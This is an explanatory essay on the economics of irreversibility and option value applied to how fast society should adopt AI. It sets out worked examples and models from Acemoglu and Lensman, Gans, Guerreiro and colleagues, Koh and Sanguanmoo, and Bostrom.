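In the example, the planner either deploys fully or not at all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, confirmed that in such a choice the prospect of better information always weakens the case for the irreversible step. The information can raise the value of waiting, but it can't change the value of the irreversible step.

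He then considered choices of degree, such as how much farmland to cover with roads. If the planner leaves an acre unpaved, she can still pave it later, so leaving it gains her something only if she turns out to prefer it as farmland. Suppose the acre will be worth either 4 more as farmland than as road or 4 less, with equal probability. Keeping it unpaved gains her nothing on average if she will never learn which is true. But if she will learn, she has an even chance of gaining 4 and otherwise loses nothing, so keeping it is worth 2. She therefore paves less when she expects to learn.

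Epstein's general condition concerns how much a slightly larger first-period choice adds to the best result the decision maker can expect later. This amount depends on her beliefs at that point. If it is a convex function of those beliefs, meaning that spreading them out raises its average, better information leads her to choose more in the first period. If it is concave, meaning that spreading them out lowers its average, she chooses less. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. The value of the unpaved acre is convex because it can't fall below zero.

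The prospect of learning more can sometimes lead a person to choose less flexibility, as an example about saving money shows. Suppose a woman has to spread her wealth over three periods, and before the second she will learn something about the return on her later savings. Saving is the flexible choice, since she can't get back what she has spent. If she doesn't mind uneven spending, the prospect of learning makes her save more, so she can take advantage of a high return. But if she strongly prefers steady spending, the same prospect makes her save less. The information will help her divide the remaining money better, and because her later years will go better, she can afford to spend more now.

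Economists disagree about how much such exceptions matter. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, consider the savings case unusual because cost-benefit analysis normally adds up the benefits of each period. Their simulations suggest that the exception comes from a strong preference for steady spending, not from risk aversion. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the effect holds whenever information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility. The two-period example adds up its benefits in the usual way, so the exception doesn't apply to it. The exception might apply to a society that couldn't tolerate even one bad period, however good the next one was likely to be.

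Narain and colleagues also show that a larger investment can be the more flexible choice. Suppose a company has to fix the size of its factory before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. If extra workers can easily make up for missing machines, a small factory leaves the company free to produce a little or a lot. If they can't, the company needs a large factory to have the same freedom, so holding back on investment would reduce its options.

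### When waiting is worth nothing

Quasi-option value depends on useful information arriving. Suppose that the researchers in the example can't discover the truth for certain, but have a test that catches a harmful technology with probability r and never raises a false alarm. Waiting for the test is worth 2 + 6r. A perfect test gives the original 8, and a useless one gives 2, which is less than the 4 from irrevocable deployment. The test has to catch more than a third of harmful technologies for waiting to be worthwhile. If only using the technology could reveal its effects, the planner would learn nothing by waiting, and r would be zero.

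Somebody also has to act on what they learn. Pannell, an economist who studied the value of better environmental information, told a reader of Pannell Discussions' *The value of a non-market value* (2025) that information has no value in this sense if nobody uses it. A government might ignore a warning because an industry has become too powerful, or because it fears falling behind another country. If the test in the example catches half of harmful technologies, and the government acts on half of the test's warnings, only a quarter of harmful technologies will be stopped. Waiting is then worth 3.5, so deploying irrevocably would be slightly better. A campaign for delay is therefore much stronger with a plan for testing the technology and a commitment to act on the results.

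Sometimes no possible finding would change a sensible decision. If the bad outcome in the example were a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 30, the planner would deploy the technology no matter what she learned, and the quasi-option value would be zero. She could still be very unsure how well the technology would perform, but resolving that uncertainty wouldn't help her choose.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

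The example gives the planner exact probabilities, but, as Collingridge objected, she might have no sound basis for them. If one expert puts the chance of a benign technology at 70 per cent and another at 95, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 86 per cent threshold, and the planner can't use the formula to decide which expert to believe. The payoffs may be just as doubtful. With the original probabilities, waiting is better than irrevocable deployment only if the harm per period is above 20.

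The OECD calls this "pure uncertainty" and gives the scale and timing of climate catastrophes as an example. It argues that the approach is still relevant because waiting may reveal something about the probabilities, although irreversible damage may also build up in the meantime. Under pure uncertainty, the planner knows why waiting might be valuable but can't reliably estimate how valuable.

She could use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as choosing the action she would regret least in the worst case. If she waits and the technology is benign, she has missed a gain of 10. If she deploys irrevocably and it is harmful, she has lost 60 that she could have avoided. The rule therefore favours waiting, but it would do so even if the chance of harm were one in a million, when deploying would be far better on average. It also relies on her estimates of the payoffs, which she may trust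 no more than the probabilities.

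## Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the two-period example, researchers find out whether the technology is harmful before the second period, even if nobody has used it. This learning by waiting is realistic if laboratory tests or experience with similar products can settle the question in time. But some of the people who build AI think they have to release it to find out what it does. This is learning by use, which economists call learning by doing. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepted that the risks were real but thought "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

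A cautious planner should wait if time alone will bring information. But if information comes only from use, she will learn nothing by waiting, so the cautious choice may be to try the technology on a small scale.

### A small trial

If only use can show whether the technology in the example is harmful, a planner who waits will have to deploy it in the second period without knowing, which is worth 2 on average. Deploying it everywhere at once, irrevocably, is worth 4.

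She could instead deploy the technology in one region that makes up a tenth of the economy. Suppose this reveals whether the technology is benign or harmful, but she can never withdraw it from that region. In the first period, she gets a tenth of the average benefit, or 0.2. In the second, she deploys it everywhere if it is benign, which adds 8 on average (0.8 × 10). If it is harmful, she deploys it nowhere else, but the region goes on losing 3, which subtracts 0.6 on average (0.2 × 3). The trial is therefore worth 0.2 + 8 − 0.6 = 7.6.

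This is almost as good as the 8 she would get if waiting were informative. A trial covering a fraction s of the economy is worth 8 − 4s, so she should make it as small as she can without losing the information.

Small trials can miss harms. If a product kills one user in a million, a trial with ten thousand users has only about a 1 per cent chance of including a death. Suppose the trial in the example catches a harmful technology with probability r, and the planner deploys everywhere if the trial finds nothing. The trial is then worth 2.2 + 5.4r, so it must catch more than a third of harmful technologies to be better than deploying everywhere immediately.

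If the planner can withdraw the technology at will, she doesn't need a trial, because full deployment is worth 10 and a revocable trial only 8.2. A trial becomes useful again if the first period alone is too dangerous. If the harmful outcome is minus 50 instead of minus 30, for example, full but revocable deployment is worth 6 and a revocable trial 7.8.

### When time alone teaches

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) worked out how fast a society should adopt a technology like AI if people learn about the danger simply as time passes. In their model, each of many sectors can use an old technology or a new one. The old technology's quality, Q_O, grows at rate g_O, and the new technology's quality, Q_N, grows at a faster rate, g_N. Sector i produces Q_O with the old technology and α_i Q_N with the new one, where α_i measures how well the new technology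 suits that sector.

The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen. If one is coming, it arrives at an average rate of λ per year. As time passes without a disaster, people lower μ, their estimate of the probability that one is coming, at the rate λμ(1 − μ) per year. If μ is 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, for instance, the estimate initially falls at a rate of 0.8 percentage points a year.

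When a disaster strikes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage of δ_i Q_N a year, so a more capable technology does more harm. These sectors then try to return to the old technology, but each fails with probability η_i. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to stop using language models even after it became clear that the models harmed students' learning.

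Before any disaster, a planner who cares about the whole of society should let sector i adopt the new technology if

α_i Q_N − Q_O > μλη_i [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α_i − δ_i)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the extra output the sector gets now by switching, and the right side is the expected loss from a disaster. The probability per year that a disaster strikes is μλ, and η_i is the probability that the sector will then be stuck. The brackets contain a stuck sector's loss, which is all the future output of the old technology (the first term) minus the future output of the new technology net of damage (the second term). Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage is at least as large as the output, so α_i − δ_i is never positive and subtracting the second term never reduces the loss.

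The discount rate, ρ, measures how much less people value a gain for each year they have to wait for it. Dividing a yearly amount that grows at rate g by ρ − g gives its total value today. If the discount rate is 4 per cent and the old technology's output grows at 2 per cent a year, its future output is worth 50 times this year's.

### Forty years or sixty

Acemoglu and Lensman then tried plausible numbers. They set the initial probability of a disaster at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters as well. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology will be stuck with it, and the yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The two technologies start equally good. The old one improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by either 2.6 or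 3.8 per cent, based on a McKinsey forecast of how much automation might add to American growth.

With these numbers, it is best to take about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

After 30 years without a disaster, for example, the slower-growing technology is about 20 per cent better than the old one. If we count the old technology's yearly output as 1, a sector that switches gains 0.197 a year. The estimated probability of a disaster has fallen to 5.3 per cent. A sector in which the damage would be twice the output should switch, because its expected loss is 0.179 a year, but one in which the damage would be three times the output should wait, because its expected loss is 0.292.

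If sectors differ only in how much damage they would suffer, there is a threshold L, and a sector should adopt the new technology if its δ_i is below L. The threshold is given by

(L − α)/(ρ − g_N) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O),

where e^(−q) is the quality of the old technology as a fraction of the quality of the new one. In the calibration, α is 1 and damages are spread evenly between 1 and 5, so the share of sectors that should have adopted is (L − 1)/4. The formula gives the following path, provided that no disaster occurs.

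| Year | Estimated probability of a disaster | Adoption if the new technology grows at 2.6% | Adoption if it grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

At 2.6 per cent, no sector should adopt the technology for the first 18 years, and the last one should adopt it in about year 43.

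These figures are very sensitive to the assumptions. If only one in ten sectors would be stuck instead of half, full adoption would come in about year 22 instead of year 43. Here too, a technology that is easier to withdraw can be adopted sooner. The figures also assume that the two technologies are equally good at first, so society loses nothing by leaving the new one alone for a while. If the new one started out 50 per cent better, about 12 per cent of sectors should adopt it immediately, and all of them by year 29. Acemoglu and Lensman describe the uncertainty about the real values as huge.

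### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

One reason to adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly is that its damage also grows faster. A sector that is stuck with the new technology after a disaster suffers a net loss every year, and the loss grows with the technology. At 2.6 per cent growth, the present value of the total loss is about 71 times the first year's loss. At 3.8 per cent, which is close to the discount rate, it is 500 times the first year's loss.

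The other reason is that delay sacrifices relatively little value. When a technology improves almost as fast as people discount the future, most of its value lies in the distant future. Adopting it a few years late gives up a small part of that value, whereas getting stuck with a harmful version could mean losses for as long as the economy lasts. If the growth rate is close enough to the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls almost to zero.

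But faster growth also makes the new technology overtake the old one sooner, which is a reason to adopt it. This effect is stronger at first. In the calibration, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology in year 9 and the slower-growing one in year 18. Adoption of the slower-growing technology doesn't move ahead until about year 22.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that damage grows with capability. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also considers damage that stays the same however good the technology becomes. In that case, faster growth leads to faster adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Which assumption is right depends on the harm. A better model can write more convincing disinformation, and Acemoglu and Lensman argue that many of the feared dangers of AI also grow with capability. But if students stop learning to write essays,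 the loss may be much the same whether the model writes well or very well.

The damage also has to be large. If the new technology would still produce more than it destroyed after a disaster, a higher growth rate would be a reason to adopt it faster.

Acemoglu and Lensman made these conditions clearer when they published the paper in 2024. The 2023 abstract required only that damages be proportional to the productivity gains, while the published abstract also requires them to be large. The published abstract also adds the qualifier "typically" to the claim that the best adoption path is convex, meaning that adoption speeds up over time. The published paper corrects a formal condition for this acceleration, which now requires the new technology's growth advantage to be below a certain level, rather than above it as in the 2023 version. Since that level rises without limit, adoption eventually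 accelerates however large the advantage is.

### What companies would do instead

A company deciding whether to adopt the technology will count only the damage it suffers itself. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, a company counts the square root of the true figure, so if society would lose four times the sector's output, the company counts only twice that output. By year 30, about 92 per cent of sectors would have adopted the slower-growing technology, although only 29 per cent should have.

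Companies may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation on social media could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms, so they might be among the first to use it.

A government could correct this by taxing each sector's use of the technology according to the harm that its companies ignore, but it would need to know a lot about every sector. A single tax rate works only if the sectors that could do the most harm to society also have the most to lose themselves. If they have the least to lose, they will adopt first whatever the rate.

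Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox," in which the government lets low-risk sectors adopt the technology freely and bars high-risk ones until a set date, by which time people should know more. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than doing nothing if companies ignore part of the damage in every sector. The government still has to identify the risky sectors, but it needs less detailed information than it would to set a separate tax for each sector.

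### When use is the teacher

The economist Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn. He calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and points out that Acemoglu and Lensman assume it. In their calibration, the estimated probability of a disaster falls from 20 to about 9 per cent over 18 years in which nobody uses the slower-growing technology. If people could learn only by using the technology, the estimate would still be 20 per cent.

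Acemoglu and Lensman defended their assumption mainly as a simplification, but also as reasonable, because people can recognise many possible misuses before a technology is in wide use. They left the study of experiments in a few sectors to later research.

Gans's own model has two periods, like the example. He assumes that the probability of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology, so a trial in a tenth of the economy has a one in ten chance of revealing a harm. With the numbers in the example, an irrevocable trial of that size would be worth 2.7, less than deploying everywhere. The best trial would cover two thirds of the economy and be worth about 4.7. The planner should still keep the technology out of part of the economy, but a much smaller part than if a small trial revealed everything.

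Gans finds that if the planner can withdraw the technology, the chance to learn is a reason to speed up, and even a pessimist may want to deploy. Suppose the probability of harm is 30 per cent instead of 20. The technology is then worth minus 2 per period on average, so a planner who could never learn more would not deploy it. But if she deploys it everywhere for one period, she will find out whether it is harmful and can keep it only if it isn't. The second period is then worth 7 on average, which brings the total for both periods to 5. With these payoffs, deploying is worthwhile as long as the probability of harm is below 40 per cent.

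Gans compares the best first-period adoption with what a planner would choose if she could never learn anything. An optimist is a planner who would adopt the technology in that situation, and a pessimist is one who wouldn't.

| | If people can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by use | Adopt more at first | Adopt less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| Learning by waiting | No change | Adopt less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

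A pessimist may therefore want to try even an irreversible technology. If the probability of harm in the example is 26 per cent, each period of use is worth minus 0.4 on average, so she would never deploy the technology if she could not learn from using it. But under Gans's assumption, an irrevocable trial covering a little under half the economy is worth about 1.4, because she might learn from it that a technology she would otherwise have rejected is safe.

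A discovery rate that rises in exact proportion to use is as much a simplification as one that doesn't depend on use. Gans accepts that testing before release works well for drugs and building materials, because they behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory. Testing is less reliable when the effects depend on how people respond. In a short study, generative AI might appear to demotivate students by making their work harder to assess, but in the long run it might help them by giving each of them personal tuition. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in tests but change people's behaviour for the worse after release. So regulators may need to learn about some of a model's effects by waiting for information and about others by allowing its use.

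Preparing for harm can change how fast a society should adopt AI. A government might invest in cybersecurity or in support for people who lose their jobs, to make any harm less severe. If people learn by use and can reverse adoption, this preparation weakens the reason to hurry, because they gain less from discovering the harm early. If they learn by waiting and can't reverse adoption, preparation makes early adoption safer, so the government can allow more of it.

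Gans also wants governments to pay for research on other ways to build AI. Discovering that a design is harmful helps a regulator much less if there is no other design to switch to. He cites research on nuclear power, where designers chose reactors by military criteria rather than safety and efficiency, and later found it hard to switch.

### Testing on some of the users

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles consider releasing a model to a limited group of users instead of releasing it to everyone or keeping it in the laboratory. They call this beta testing, the software industry's term for trying out an unfinished product in this way. In their analysis, the probability of learning something rises with the number of users until it reaches 100 per cent. With fewer users than that, the probability falls by a smaller proportion than the size of the group.

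For example, suppose the probability that a test is informative is the square root of the share of the population that takes part. A test on 1 per cent of the population then has a 10 per cent chance of being informative, and a test on a quarter of it has a 50 per cent chance. If the probability equalled the share, it would match Gans's model. If a tiny group were enough for an informative test, testing would be almost as safe as learning by waiting.

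Even an informative test leaves some doubt because, in the model, short-run harm can differ from long-run harm. A month of testing might show that a chatbot helps fraudsters, for example, but not that people who rely on it for years lose skills.

Developers will not choose the right amount of testing by themselves, since they don't bear all the harm their products do to other people. The usual remedy in economics is a tax equal to that harm, or liability for it afterwards. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) favours liability, which, according to the abstract, works better in many scenarios than restrictions imposed in advance.

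Guerreiro and colleagues argue that such charges give developers the wrong incentive when developers and regulators disagree about the risk. Suppose a model might do 100 worth of harm, and the regulator thinks this is 20 per cent likely. She wants the developer to act as though it faced an expected cost of 20. If the developer thinks the harm is only 5 per cent likely, a charge of 100 for causing it gives the developer an expected cost of only 5. The regulator could make up the difference by raising the charge to 400. But she can't see what the developer believes, and if it thinks the harm is 10 per cent likely, its expected cost will be 40, twice what she intended.

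Their solution is for the regulator to decide directly, in two stages. First, she either allows the release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, she uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the model to everyone or must withdraw it. She doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and under their assumptions this policy achieves the best possible outcome for society.

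In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found instead that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, and that combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap. The policy advice therefore depends on how the model is set up. The 2026 version has not been peer reviewed.

"Best" also means best according to society's beliefs, and the model assumes that developers are more optimistic than society. If the developers turned out to be right, compulsory testing would mostly have delayed a useful product.

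Regulators already run similar sandboxes in other industries. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015 that let companies try out financial products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The United States and Germany test self-driving vehicles in controlled environments before deciding how widely to allow them. These sandboxes limit how many people use a product, whereas the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose limits which sectors may use it.

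When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their paper, people often thought it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. The researchers now point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, partly to learn about its risks before a wider release. So a company will sometimes limit a release voluntarily. But a company that ignores some of the harm its product could cause will still tend to run too small a test or release too early, so the argument for regulation remains.

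### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, which may mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. The company can stop at any level but can never go back to a lower one. Both the company and the regulator learn more as the technology grows and as time passes, and the company always knows at least as much as the regulator.

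The two kinds of information can depend on each other. Suppose a drug causes a rare cancer after twenty years. A million people could take it for one year, or a hundred people for twenty, without anyone noticing a problem. The danger would become clear only after many people had taken it for a long time. Later evidence can also change how people interpret what they saw at a smaller scale, and the model allows for this too.

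The technology is either good or bad for society. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps how far the company may scale the technology. Below the cap, the company does as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator raises the cap when the evidence is good enough and otherwise leaves it unchanged. She sets the cap at the level to which she would scale the technology if she controlled it and knew only what she knows now.

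In the example's small trial, the regulator caps the technology at a tenth of full scale in the first period. If the technology proves benign, she raises the cap to full scale. If it proves harmful, she keeps the cap at a tenth, because the company can't withdraw what it has already deployed.

Their first theorem concerns a regulator who doesn't know how the company learns or exactly how its interests differ from society's. It shows that no other policy, including taxes of any shape, guarantees her a better result. The company may know no more than she does, and in that case she can't do better than to control the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that.

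It is harder to show that the speed limit never leaves the regulator worse off than choosing the speed herself. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, she gets what she would have chosen. If it goes slower, it may have seen bad news that she hasn't, or it may want to keep its options open in case bad news arrives. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, a danger serious enough to hold the company back is also a good reason for society to hold back. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to find out what it is.

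This reasoning holds only if the company never gains from scaling up a technology that harms society. A platform that profits from disinformation would probably scale up to the cap even if it knew the technology was harmful, and society would then rely entirely on what the regulator knew.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to the policy. Suppose she announced a ten-year ban on scaling beyond a certain level, whatever the evidence. If good news arrived after two years, she would want to lift the ban, and a company that expected this might not take the ban seriously. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where she could switch to another policy that would be at least as good against every kind of company and better against some. They prove that, if the number of technology levels is finite, the adaptive speed limit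 is the only time-consistent policy among those with the best worst-case guarantee.

She would want to keep the cap later because it is always the one she would choose at that moment, given the latest evidence and the technology already in use. Other policies can offer the same guarantee at first, but they combine the cap with payments she would later want to change. For example, a policy might reward the company for getting closer to the cap. At some point, she would do better to remove the reward, so that a company with private bad news had less reason to continue.

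A slower pace can give people time to make a technology safer as well as to find out whether it is safe. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to their model by letting a bad technology become good at some rate, for example because of safety research or new laws. They assume that this rate does not rise, and may fall, as the technology gets larger. Waiting then has an additional benefit, and both theorems still hold.

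The theorems don't tell a regulator how strict the limit should be. If the evidence is reassuring enough, the limit could be so high that no company ever reaches it. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because by the time they wrote, in June 2026, continued scaling had taught people a lot and had not caused significant harm. However, a risk can turn out well and still have been too large to take. We also can't observe what people would have learned during a pause.

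Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them. In their model, the regulator can see how far the company has scaled the technology, and the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, so the company never exceeds it. A real regulator would have to choose something to measure, such as the computing power used in training or the number of users, and a company might make its AI model more capable without increasing either. The economic model also has only one company and one regulator, so it doesn't cover what happens if a rival in another country faces no cap.

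## When both acting and waiting have irreversible costs

Suppose a government suspects that a gas from power stations is harmful and orders the stations to fit filters. If the gas turns out to be harmless, the government can repeal the order, but the power companies can't get back the money they spent. If the government waits for more evidence and the gas turns out to be harmful, the government can't remove the gas that has already built up in the air. The economist Robert Pindyck analysed this problem in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). The unrecoverable cost of the filters is a reason to wait, and the permanent damage is a reason to act early, but an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out both reasons.

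In Pindyck's model, greater uncertainty is usually a reason to adopt a policy later, because adopting it commits society to a large cost, whereas waiting another month adds only a month's pollution. This reasoning is weaker if one more month could cause a sudden collapse, such as that of a fishery. In a 1996 study of climate policy, Charles Kolstad found that unrecoverable investment in cutting emissions mattered more than the build-up of greenhouse gases. A country that has emitted too much can partly make up for it by emitting less later, so its past emissions constrain it only if it would later want its emissions to be below zero.

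The two-period example left out any cost of this kind. Waiting was worth 8 and irrevocable deployment 4. If waiting also has an unrecoverable cost k, perhaps for setting up an inspectorate, it is worth 8 − k, which is still better as long as k is below 4. The margin is smaller if the planner might be able to withdraw the technology. If there is an even chance that she can't, deploying now is worth 7, so waiting is worse if k is above 1. Only the unrecoverable part of the cost counts toward k, so if she spends 5 on the inspectorate and could sell its equipment for 2, k is 3.

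Delay can also permanently close an option. If a temporary restraint has probability q of never ending, even for a benign technology, waiting is worth 8(1 − q). Irrevocable deployment is then better if q is above one half.

A ban on research closes a different option, which is to improve a technology until it is worth keeping even if it proves harmful. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans considers a technology whose harm is fixed but whose benefits grow with research. Suppose each advance adds 10 to its value, and the harm, if there is any, is 15. A harmful version is worth minus 5 after one advance, so society should abandon it, but it is worth 5 after two, so society should keep it. This is one reason Gans finds that bans on adoption or research can leave society worse off than taxes or liability. The argument fails if the harm grows as fast as the benefits, as Acemoglu and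 Lensman assume it does.

### The precautionary principle

The 1992 Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle covers "threats of serious or irreversible damage", which, read literally, includes damage that is irreversible but trivial. It rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular measure, and opponents of a measure can still argue that it isn't cost-effective.

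Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden on whoever proposes an activity to show that it is safe. Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle can forbid every course of action, including doing nothing. If a regulator approves a new medicine, its side effects may kill people, but if she withholds it until she is sure, patients it would have saved may die. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people tend to overlook one of these dangers.

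Sunstein proposed a narrower principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Regulators should give something up to stay flexible when a harm would be irreversible, and they should take even unlikely catastrophes seriously. If nobody can estimate the probabilities, choosing the course with the least bad worst case may be sensible, provided that this doesn't impose extreme burdens of its own.

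People disagree about whether that condition holds for AI. Sunstein's principle supports being able to pause if, as some think, a pause would mean a few years of slower economic growth. Others think a pause would lead to millions of deaths, in which case pausing and continuing may both be catastrophic.

### An operation for a fatal illness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, now stresses that people would die while we delayed building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and superintelligence would far surpass them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building such systems to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics have compared it to Russian roulette. The patient may die on the operating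 table, but she will also die if she never has the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared our aims could cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy and the median age. With superintelligence, he supposes, everyone could have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 per cent, which would give an average of some 1,400 more years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

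(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misread. In a comment under the online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the same arithmetic would justify killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent could live 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that he had meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk was acceptable. The calculation also leaves out the possibility of launching later, when the risk might be lower.

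### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model includes that possibility. Before the launch, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year (m₀ = 0.025), and after a successful launch a 1 in 1,400 chance (m₁). The risk that a launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r as safety research advances. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105. The delay that gives people the longest average life is

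t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay at all if this is negative.

Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it to 18 per cent, so 2 more people in every 100 would survive the launch. But about 2.5 in 100 would die of other causes during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses about 2 in 100. Because the gain and the loss are so close, the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, waiting a year saves 5 in 100 and loses little more than 1, so a much longer delay is worthwhile.

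| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

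(Bostrom's own table has 14 years instead of 31 in the last column, a slip that a reader found by running the model again.)

The best delay is longest when the risk is high and progress is slow but not negligible, because researchers soon finish most of the work if progress is fast, and people die waiting for a launch that is no safer if there is hardly any. The risk at launch can still be high. In this model, with progress of 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, however high it started.

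These delays depend heavily on the assumed death rate, which is too high for the near future. Deaths of 170,000 a day amount to about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's 2.5 per cent. Bostrom gets the higher figure by spreading deaths evenly over time, as though a child were as likely to die next year as a ninety-year-old. At a death rate of 1 per cent, which allows for some ageing of the population during the wait, the best delay for a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to more than eight years.

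Bostrom also tests other assumptions. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, the delay rises to 11.3 years, because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the delay falls to 6.7 years. If people also value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries, it rises to 8.4 years.

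A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence would be another reason to wait longer, because fewer people would die in the meantime. Bostrom calculates the effect of such a breakthrough but doesn't estimate how likely one is. One of his readers thought this was a serious omission.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

So far, safety research has progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers build AGI and before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research.

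In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 per cent for less than four months, then 25 per cent for a year, and then 5 per cent again. A risk that starts at 50 per cent falls to about 39 per cent by the time AGI arrives and to about 20 per cent after the two fast stages. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, exactly as long as those stages. Another year of pausing would lower the risk by only one percentage point.

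If developers could reach AGI sooner, the best choice in this scenario would be to skip the five slow years and still pause for 1.3 years, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The risk at launch would be 26 per cent instead of 20, but people would get the benefits five years earlier.

The advice works only if developers can pause once they have AGI. If competition forced them to launch immediately, hurrying would mean launching at a 50 per cent risk instead of 39 per cent. If they could pause, they would also have to protect the undeployed AGI from theft and prevent it from doing harm inside the laboratory. Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of safety research after AGI arrives, but it is a guess, because nobody has measured the rates of progress in the scenario.

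He also considers what developers should do if they don't know the risk but can test for it. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous system fails repeatedly. The launch date depends on the results, with developers launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 23 to 21 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15 to 17 per cent, because the developers launch systems that look safe sooner. As with quasi-option value, the tests are useful only if the developers act on the results.

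### Whose interests count

All these calculations count only people who are alive now. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view, while an impersonal view also counts people who might be born later. Bostrom acknowledges that he is considering only part of the question. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too but set it aside. He doesn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as the one he would endorse overall, but he thinks it deserves some weight alongside other views.

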